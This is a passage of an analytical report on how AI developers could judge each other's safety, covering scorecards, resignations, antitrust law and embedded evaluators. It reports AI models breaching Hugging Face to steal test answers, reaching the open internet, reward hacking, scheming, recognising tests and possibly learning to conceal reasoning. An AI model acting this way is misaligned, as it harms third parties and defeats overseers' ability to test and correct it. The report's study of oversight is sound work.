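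That is a harsh reading of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained. A judge should distinguish a company that argues openly for a new promise from one that quietly deletes the old one. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell them apart unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. But even an honest revision is bad for a competitor that relied on the original.

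### What the public scorecards found

A public scorecard rates several developers against a common list of safety criteria. The Future of Life Institute published the newest broad one in July 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gave seven experts the evidence available up to 3 June, including answers from the five companies that returned its questionnaire. The experts graded the domains they knew best against absolute standards and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

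Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and Meta scored 1.32, a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the top three had scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76.

The existential safety grade matters most for the assist clause. It covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, and no company did better. A company deciding whether to help a rival that is close to AGI should give this grade far more weight than the overall grade.

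The panel's judgement warrants some caution. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a wide split. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, a call that a careful developer might reject. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose strategy officer later published nine complaints about Anthropic. Founding the group gives her a known position on regulation, although Anthropic still came first.

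In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues addressed the narrower question of how much a company's framework commits it to do. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, and the median was 18. The standard is demanding, but a company could reach 51 per cent by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

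These scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was rewritten in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the earlier scores are best used as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues checked how far companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, while the average company met 16. Some passes are weak evidence of good conduct. For example, eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures because they had no models that made any.

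AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives the most weight to preventing extreme risks. Its July 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of criteria matters.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 |
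|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 67% |
| Microsoft | not rated | 18% | 3% | 73% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | not rated |

Microsoft did well on the White House commitments and very badly on AI Lab Watch. The commitments include things most large software companies can do, such as reporting what a product is for, offering rewards for finding flaws and supporting education. AI Lab Watch gives a fifth of its marks for preventing an AI system from scheming against its developer, and Microsoft scored 2 per cent on that.

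Small changes in weighting can also reverse the order at the top. Anthropic leads OpenAI in the framework study because of its governance score, 49 per cent against 35. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total instead of 25, and the other categories shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. On the White House commitments, OpenAI leads by a single indicator. At AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind leads OpenAI by about 3.6 points before rounding, and 2.7 of those come from one category, boosting safety research.

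Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind only in the framework study. Its framework describes threats in more detail and commits it to more monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also consider research and testing, where Google DeepMind has done more. A rival deciding whether to match Meta's safeguards would need evidence of research and testing, because detailed commitments offer protection only if the company carries them out.

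Anthropic comes first or second on all four scorecards, but a judge shouldn't treat these rankings as independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. All four raters also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the institute says it must assume official reports are truthful.

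The risk in that assumption became clear within weeks. The institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI later reported that in late May one of its teams had seen models under test reach the open internet. The scorecard was built from public documents, so the experts could not have known this, and OpenAI's published tests may well have been the best in the industry. But OpenAI was failing to act on a risk its own team had seen, and the ranking did not reflect that.

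### Does disclosing an accident count for or against a developer?

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills by stealing the answers.

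OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But OpenAI had not stopped the attack, and the way it learned that it was responsible was embarrassing. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company's investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found out that they had already been revoked.

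OpenAI disclosed the worst facts in its technical report on 26 August. Besides the sighting in late May, an alert in June had failed to stop the evaluation, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, as The Next Web reported. Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

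Failing to notice a warning sign is a different fault from failing to act on one. If nobody had understood what the models were doing in May, that would be a failure of competence, which better monitoring might fix. The June alert is more troubling because somebody did notice, and the test went on. Either the people who could have stopped it preferred not to, or the people who wanted to stop it lacked the authority. OpenAI's remedy directly addresses this failure to act. According to CyberScoop, staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if it remains unresolved. A judge can later ask how often the automatic pause has operated and whether anyone overrode it.

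OpenAI deserves some credit for candour, though more for its August report than for its July announcement. When it made the July announcement, Hugging Face had already published and was reconstructing the attack. Three days after the announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. The August report contained damaging facts about OpenAI's internal warnings that Hugging Face could not have found on its own servers. However, two independent research firms published their own reports the same day, so even then OpenAI was not acting in private. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identified matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

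A judge can weigh the accident and the disclosure separately. The invented accident rates from before were 5 per cent a year for a careful developer and 20 per cent for a careless one. Suppose that 90 per cent of careful developers would disclose an accident, but only 45 per cent of careless ones. If the judge starts out 50 per cent sure that a developer is careful, learning of an accident should lower that to 20 per cent, and learning that the developer disclosed it should raise it to 33 per cent.

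The judge, however, would put the chance that a silent developer is careful at 51 per cent, because most silent developers had no accident to report. Even a judge who gives full credit for honesty will therefore trust a silent developer more than one that discloses an accident, and developers who know this have a reason to keep quiet. But they also risk exposure, and the judge's estimate for a developer caught hiding an accident would fall to about 4 per cent, since so few careful developers would hide one. On these figures, a developer that cared only about the judge's opinion would do better to disclose if its chance of exposure were above roughly 38 per cent. Victims who publish, employees who talk and assessors who work inside the company all raise that chance.

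On balance, the Hugging Face incident should lower a judge's confidence in OpenAI, mostly because of the June alert, but by less than if a journalist had uncovered the same facts. It is a poor basis for preferring Anthropic, whose models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The incident is evidence about how OpenAI handles powerful models before release, when outsiders see least. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is dangerous to its users, because OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards for the test. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the product's normal settings.

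### How much a resignation should weigh

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

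Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to doubt his sincerity, even though a post with more than 115 million views brings its own rewards. But being sincere doesn't mean he has new information. His warning was about where the whole industry is heading, so it does little to help a judge decide whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. People who share his fears may also stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, while judging current models to be low-risk.

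Robinson's complaint is closer to what a judge needs. It concerns one company's culture, and the person in charge of its safety reports is well placed to notice when the published account differs from the actual work. But "broken" could mean that managers ignored alarming results, or that nobody could get a decision out of a committee. A specific claim, such as which finding the company left out of which report, would be much more useful because others could check it. At the other extreme is the letter from Mrinank Sharma, who had earlier stepped down as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* joked that it expressed a deep concern for "something", and a letter that vague should hardly change a judge's assessment.

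Counting resignations can be misleading too. A company without a safety team won't have resignations from one, and the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Companies that recruit people who worry about AI should expect more protest resignations. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement at frontier developers since 2023, and some of those who protested had joined to make AI safer.

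OpenAI's loss of safety staff is harder to explain away. Gizmodo traces the departures back to Jan Leike, who left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the team that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power. In the summer of 2026 the company lost its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

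A series of departures like this is stronger evidence if the departures are independent. Suppose each is one and a half times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. A judge who started at even odds would be 88 per cent confident that the company is careless after five independent departures. If all five people left because of the same reorganisation, their departures count as one piece of evidence, and the judge would be only 60 per cent confident. The summer's departures came during a wider change of executives before OpenAI's planned sale of shares, so the right figure is probably closer to 60 per cent.

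OpenAI's handling of the teams is better evidence than individuals' reasons for leaving them, because it was the company's own choice. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team within a year of announcing it, and disbanded the successor, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. Moving safety researchers into the groups that build models could be an improvement, if it gives them more say over what the company releases. According to a description quoted by The Next Web, the latest reorganisation gives them a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". OpenAI could support that account by publishing how many people and how much computing power it now devotes to safety, and naming a launch that those people delayed.

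## When a competitor is the judge

If OpenAI published those figures, someone would still have to decide whether they were good enough. When a cooperative commitment names no other judge, the company that made it decides. Both the assist clause and Anthropic's Appendix A therefore leave the judgment of a developer to one of its competitors.

### What a rival knows and what it stands to lose

A competitor that has trained a frontier model knows things that other judges might take months to learn, such as which safety tests are easy to pass, how long a thorough test takes, and where its own managers have wanted to cut corners. It may also have hired former employees of the developer it is judging.

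Some of a competitor's mistakes in judging also hurt the competitor itself. If OpenAI lent researchers and computers to a reckless company, it would strengthen that company and weaken itself, so it has good reason to look hard for faults before agreeing to help.

A competitor acting as judge has much less reason to worry about refusing a rival that deserved help. If it refuses, it keeps its customers, while most of the harm from a more dangerous race falls on other people. An unfavourable verdict is also less burdensome for the judge under most of the commitments described so far. For example, OpenAI can keep its business and Anthropic can avoid a delay by finding fault with a rival.

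The earlier bar for trust, *L* / (*L* + *G*), can include this saving. Suppose the loss *L* and the gain *G* describe the public's interests, and the judge must also give up *C* of its own whatever the rival turns out to be like. It will cooperate only if

*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*L* + *G*).

With *L* and *G* both equal to 1, as in the example of matching safeguards, the bar without *C* is 0.5. A private cost of 0.5 raises it to 0.75. A private cost of 1 raises it to 1, and then no evidence about the rival could be enough. This can happen even when the judge is honest, because people whose jobs and shares depend on a refusal tend to find the reasons for it persuasive.

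Outsiders can partly correct for the bias, because a competitor's approval is better evidence than its disapproval. Suppose a competitor would approve 40 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones. An observer who started at even odds should be 80 per cent confident that a rival is trustworthy if the competitor approves it, and still 40 per cent confident if it doesn't. This works only while approving a rival puts the competitor at a disadvantage. If two companies agreed to praise each other, their praise would be very weak evidence.

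Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than Anthropic itself, to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. It also warns that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like. Two competitors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on each other even if neither had money at stake.

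### Who would decide inside OpenAI

The "we" in OpenAI's clause could mean any of four people or groups, and the company has not publicly said which. Sam Altman, the chief executive, would probably see evidence about a rival first. The company's board supervises him. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells or merges material assets, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so the Foundation could block a full merger with a rival. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the right, at least on paper, to approve the company's safety and security decisions, and it can halt a model's release.

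In May 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

His testimony is the best available evidence that people inside OpenAI can overrule its commercial plans. But delaying a launch is a small sacrifice compared with leaving the race, and there is little public detail about when or why the committee did it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff, so they would depend on the company's employees for most of what they knew about a rival. The committee's known powers are also limited to stopping things. It might be able to stop OpenAI from releasing models that compete with a rival's, but nothing public shows that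 it could order the company to lend that rival its researchers.

The two boards are also largely the same people. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the company's restructuring, counts 11 directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. If the company's board refused to assist a rival and the Foundation reviewed the refusal, the reviewers would have a different legal duty, to the mission and the public, but nine of the 11 would be reconsidering a decision they had already defended on the company's board.

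Some directors could also lose money outside OpenAI. Two who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. If OpenAI decided to stop competing, it might buy less from those companies, which gives him another reason to hope that no rival qualifies.

### Who would decide inside Anthropic

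Anthropic has assigned the work more clearly, but it hasn't specifically assigned anyone to judge competitors, and Appendix A also uses "we". The Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei would presumably do it, since they already decide how risk assessments affect the company's plans.

The nearest thing to a written verdict on competitors is an analysis Anthropic sometimes has to include in its risk reports, setting out what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It has to write this analysis only when it uses the risks from other companies' models to justify going ahead, in which case its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may also have to approve the report. It has no matching duty when competitors might be careful enough to require it to slow down.

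Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to require an external review of a risk report, a power that OpenAI's committee is not known to have. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. If the trustees doubted what Anthropic had written about a competitor, they could get another opinion without having to persuade Amodei.

Employees could also object. At least 200 of them receive each risk report unredacted, and staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. An employee who believed that Anthropic was ignoring a careful competitor could therefore report it internally, but the competitor couldn't use this process.

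### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried judging each other on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models so they would not interfere with the tests.

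Neither company's models did clearly better in OpenAI's tests. The two Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, did very well at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both got a perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret, as did o3. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. On tests of scheming, roughly whether a model deceives people or works against them, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

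The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made up more of the answers. OpenAI credited the Claude models with recognising their uncertainty but thought the refusals made them less useful. Another judge, especially one choosing a model for a hospital, could have weighed refusals against made-up answers differently.

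Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. None appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), and o3 was the strongest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI accepted that its models had room to improve here, and wrote that GPT-5, released in the meantime, was significantly better.

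The exchange shows that competitors can test each other fairly, at least when the stakes are low. In one jailbreak test, the grading software made mistakes, and OpenAI reported that the Claude models did about as well as o3 once it allowed for those mistakes. A company looking for a reason to fail its rival could have published the uncorrected score. OpenAI also acknowledged that some of its tests were unequal. In one, it replayed to Claude conversations that its human testers had written to defeat particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did better than o3 on these, which OpenAI thought was to be expected.

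But the companies were judging models, and their cooperative commitments require a judgement about developers. OpenAI tested Claude only through the public interface that customers use. It wanted to learn what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, and did not estimate how likely real harm was. Such tests can't show whether Anthropic would postpone a profitable launch, how well it protects its model weights, or what its unreleased models can do. The missing monitoring and the alert that nobody acted on, which lay behind the Hugging Face attack, were faults in the company, so a competitor could have tested every model OpenAI sold without finding them.

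Neither company had promised to do anything if the other did well, so OpenAI's researchers could be generous about Claude's perfect score on the password test without harming their employer.

### Nuclear operators who grade one another

The companies that run American nuclear plants have graded one another for more than four decades, with money and careers at stake. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The staff there caught the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

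A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not the public, so the executives know which of their colleagues runs a bad plant.

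The operators accepted this because they expected to suffer for one another's accidents. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against nuclear power, or led the government to close plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. Federal law also requires the owners of every reactor in the country to contribute to the compensation after a large enough accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

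The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore costs an operator money. The other operators share the insurer's losses and would pay for a grade that was too generous, so they have a reason to want accurate grades.

Secrecy made it easier for plants to be candid. A manager is more likely to show visitors a recurring fault if newspapers won't report it, and other plants can then check for the same fault. But the public couldn't tell whether the grades were fair or whether anyone acted on them. A campaign group tried to obtain reports that the institute had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, but an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep them confidential.

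Private pressure could also be slow. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. The institute helped to push out the company's leaders only after the shutdown, when its president sent the owner a scathing assessment.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that made this work. Most nuclear operators in 1979 had local monopolies, so a bad grade for one did not win customers for another, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same businesses. No jointly owned insurer makes Anthropic pay for OpenAI's accidents. The developers share some risk, because a catastrophe at one could lead to strict laws for all of them, but until then each can gain from a rival's embarrassment. A mutual insurer would change these incentives more than an exchange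 of test results could, because companies would lose money by misjudging one another.

### What competitors may tell each other

Direct competitors that want to judge one another also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts what rivals may agree to do. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts examine most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, so courts don't consider justifications for them.

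In a 2021 law journal article mainly about European law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued that cooperation on AI safety could conflict with competition law. They argued that the risk depended heavily on the form of cooperation, and that companies could reduce it through careful design.

The 2025 exchange carried fairly little legal risk because the models were already on sale. Collaboration that needs access to unreleased models and private safety research may face greater legal uncertainty, according to an article in Lawfare. Unfortunately, this is the information a judge needs most. To apply Appendix A, Anthropic has to know whether competitors will soon have highly capable models. If the companies told each other their launch plans, they could use that information to coordinate their launches, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

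This uncertainty already affects narrower kinds of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information, through an industry nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum, about attempts to copy their models' abilities by collecting the models' outputs. The companies weren't sure how much the law let them share. At the end of the previous administration, the US authorities had withdrawn their general guidance on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked in February 2026 for views on a replacement, including what it should say about sharing data.

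### Agreeing to slow down

In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause its frontier work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement with those features could be illegal *per se* because, on its face, it would be a deal between competitors to limit what they produce.

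Felstead compares several versions of a pausing scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, because section 1 applies only to agreements, but high if the developers sign a contract to stop together. A version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

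Competitors will trust a pause more if it includes binding promises, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating. But these terms are also evidence of an illegal agreement, and a plaintiff's lawyer would use the documents that record them to prove that the companies had made a deal.

Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors in court. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat AI differently, because the people at risk include many who never bought anything from the developers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times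 the harm.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

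The obvious weakness in the case is that companies facing the same danger and public pressure may slow down without agreeing to. Working together for several weeks doesn't prove that they agreed on a pace. But the complaint should worry anyone who writes conditional promises. "We will slow down if you do" is useful because it invites a rival to respond, and the plaintiffs argue that the invitation and the response together form a contract.

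American officials did little to reassure the companies in 2026. In April Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion at a university event, said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are asking for protection from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

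Some in Congress were more receptive. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Opponents disagreed about how much the companies wanted. Amodei's proposed waiver was narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

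Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that many industries have set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would be a sensible first step for a joint testing scheme, although consumers and state governments could still sue.

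### Refusing a rival together

A group of developers might decide jointly that a competitor isn't safe enough. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those it considered safe. It refused to approve a burner made by Radiant Burners, and utilities that belonged to the association would not supply gas for it. Radiant claimed that its burner was safer than approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, and that its competitors had influenced them. The court held that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott.

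Two years later, in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, the court considered the case of a Texas securities dealer. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections to him and refused to tell him why. It argued that federal law gave it the job of regulating its members. The court ruled that this could not excuse a boycott without notice, an explanation or a chance to respond.

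In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the court narrowed *Silver*, which had seemed to set a general rule that competitors must give a hearing before they exclude someone. A buying cooperative of office suppliers had expelled a member without a hearing, and the court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. Judges should condemn such an expulsion outright only in certain cases, such as when the group has market power or controls something a business needs to compete.

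Suppose Alder and Birch run a club for careful developers and refuse to admit Cedar. If members get only a newsletter about safety research, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and Cedar would have to show that its exclusion harmed competition. If cloud companies will rent their best chips only to members, the club looks much more like the gas association. Either way, Alder and Birch would be in a stronger position if they had used published criteria, told Cedar how it fell short and considered its reply, because they could then show that they excluded Cedar for safety reasons.

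A developer that judges alone has no such reason to be fair. OpenAI can decide that Cedar doesn't qualify for assistance without making an agreement with anyone, so section 1 doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to give Cedar its reasons. A favourable verdict is legally much riskier, because it would lead to one of the Charter's "case-by-case agreements", under which OpenAI would stop competing with Cedar. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a deal in which one bar exam course provider agreed not to compete with another in Georgia. OpenAI and Cedar could merge instead, but the authorities can challenge a merger that would substantially reduce competition. The likely cost of these legal fights is part of *C*, the private cost of cooperating, so antitrust law gives OpenAI one more reason to find that no rival is good enough.

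## When independent evaluators are the judge

An evaluator from outside the industry can find a developer trustworthy without losing customers or delaying a product. The private cost *C* that makes a competitor reluctant to approve a rival is therefore close to zero for an outsider. A court also couldn't forbid the outsider's verdict as an agreement between competitors. But an outsider usually hasn't trained a frontier model, and it can see only what the developer shows it.

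### Three levels of access

Suppose Birch says it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An evaluator with only public documents can check whether any of them contradict the claim. One that can also test Birch's finished model will learn how the model behaves, but nothing about the monitoring. An evaluator working inside Birch can count the agents running on its computers and compare the total with the monitoring records.

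The public scorecards mostly work at the first level. A developer can go a little further by showing a reviewer its confidential documents. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer with such drafts can find flaws in the argument but must trust the company on many of the facts.

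Evaluators can gather their own evidence by testing the model, but the results are easy to misread. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. On the British government's hacking tests, models performed up to 59 per cent better when they could process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

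Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples it showed signs of suspecting an alignment test. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, a broader judgment that can also draw on documents, interviews and company procedures. Judging a developer requires an assessment. In an early account of its work, UK AISI, the British government body that tests AI models, said the science was not yet developed enough for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

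Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, gives three reasons why testing a model shortly before release isn't enough. First, the company may use the model internally long before then, and a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor. Second, many risks depend on company procedure, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model able to both deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and behave differently afterwards.

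The attack on Hugging Face supports the first two points, because it came mostly from an unreleased prototype and happened after an alert had failed to stop the test. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. This helps evaluators find problems sooner but doesn't show them what the company does about an alert. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to work inside developers, but the facts of the attack don't depend on Apollo.

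An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what such an assessor could examine, including checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. A tendency to scheme might be visible in an early checkpoint but hidden by the end of training. Training data can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded the scheming, and whether the cause was one faulty data set or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks, which would be harder to fix.

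The assessor could also examine records of the developer's decisions. Suppose Birch notices alarming reasoning in a model and trains it on examples of nicer reasoning, repeating this each time the problem returns. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them Birch may have taught the model to conceal its reasoning. Someone who saw only the final model, or even all the training data, could miss this. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards, but thinks even a plausible chance that it is justifies looking.

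### The arrangements of autumn 2026

On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture, a large consulting firm, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, as the company's first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR, whose staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic may require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

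Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings. Two of them published many of the terms themselves, in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two assessors' jobs.

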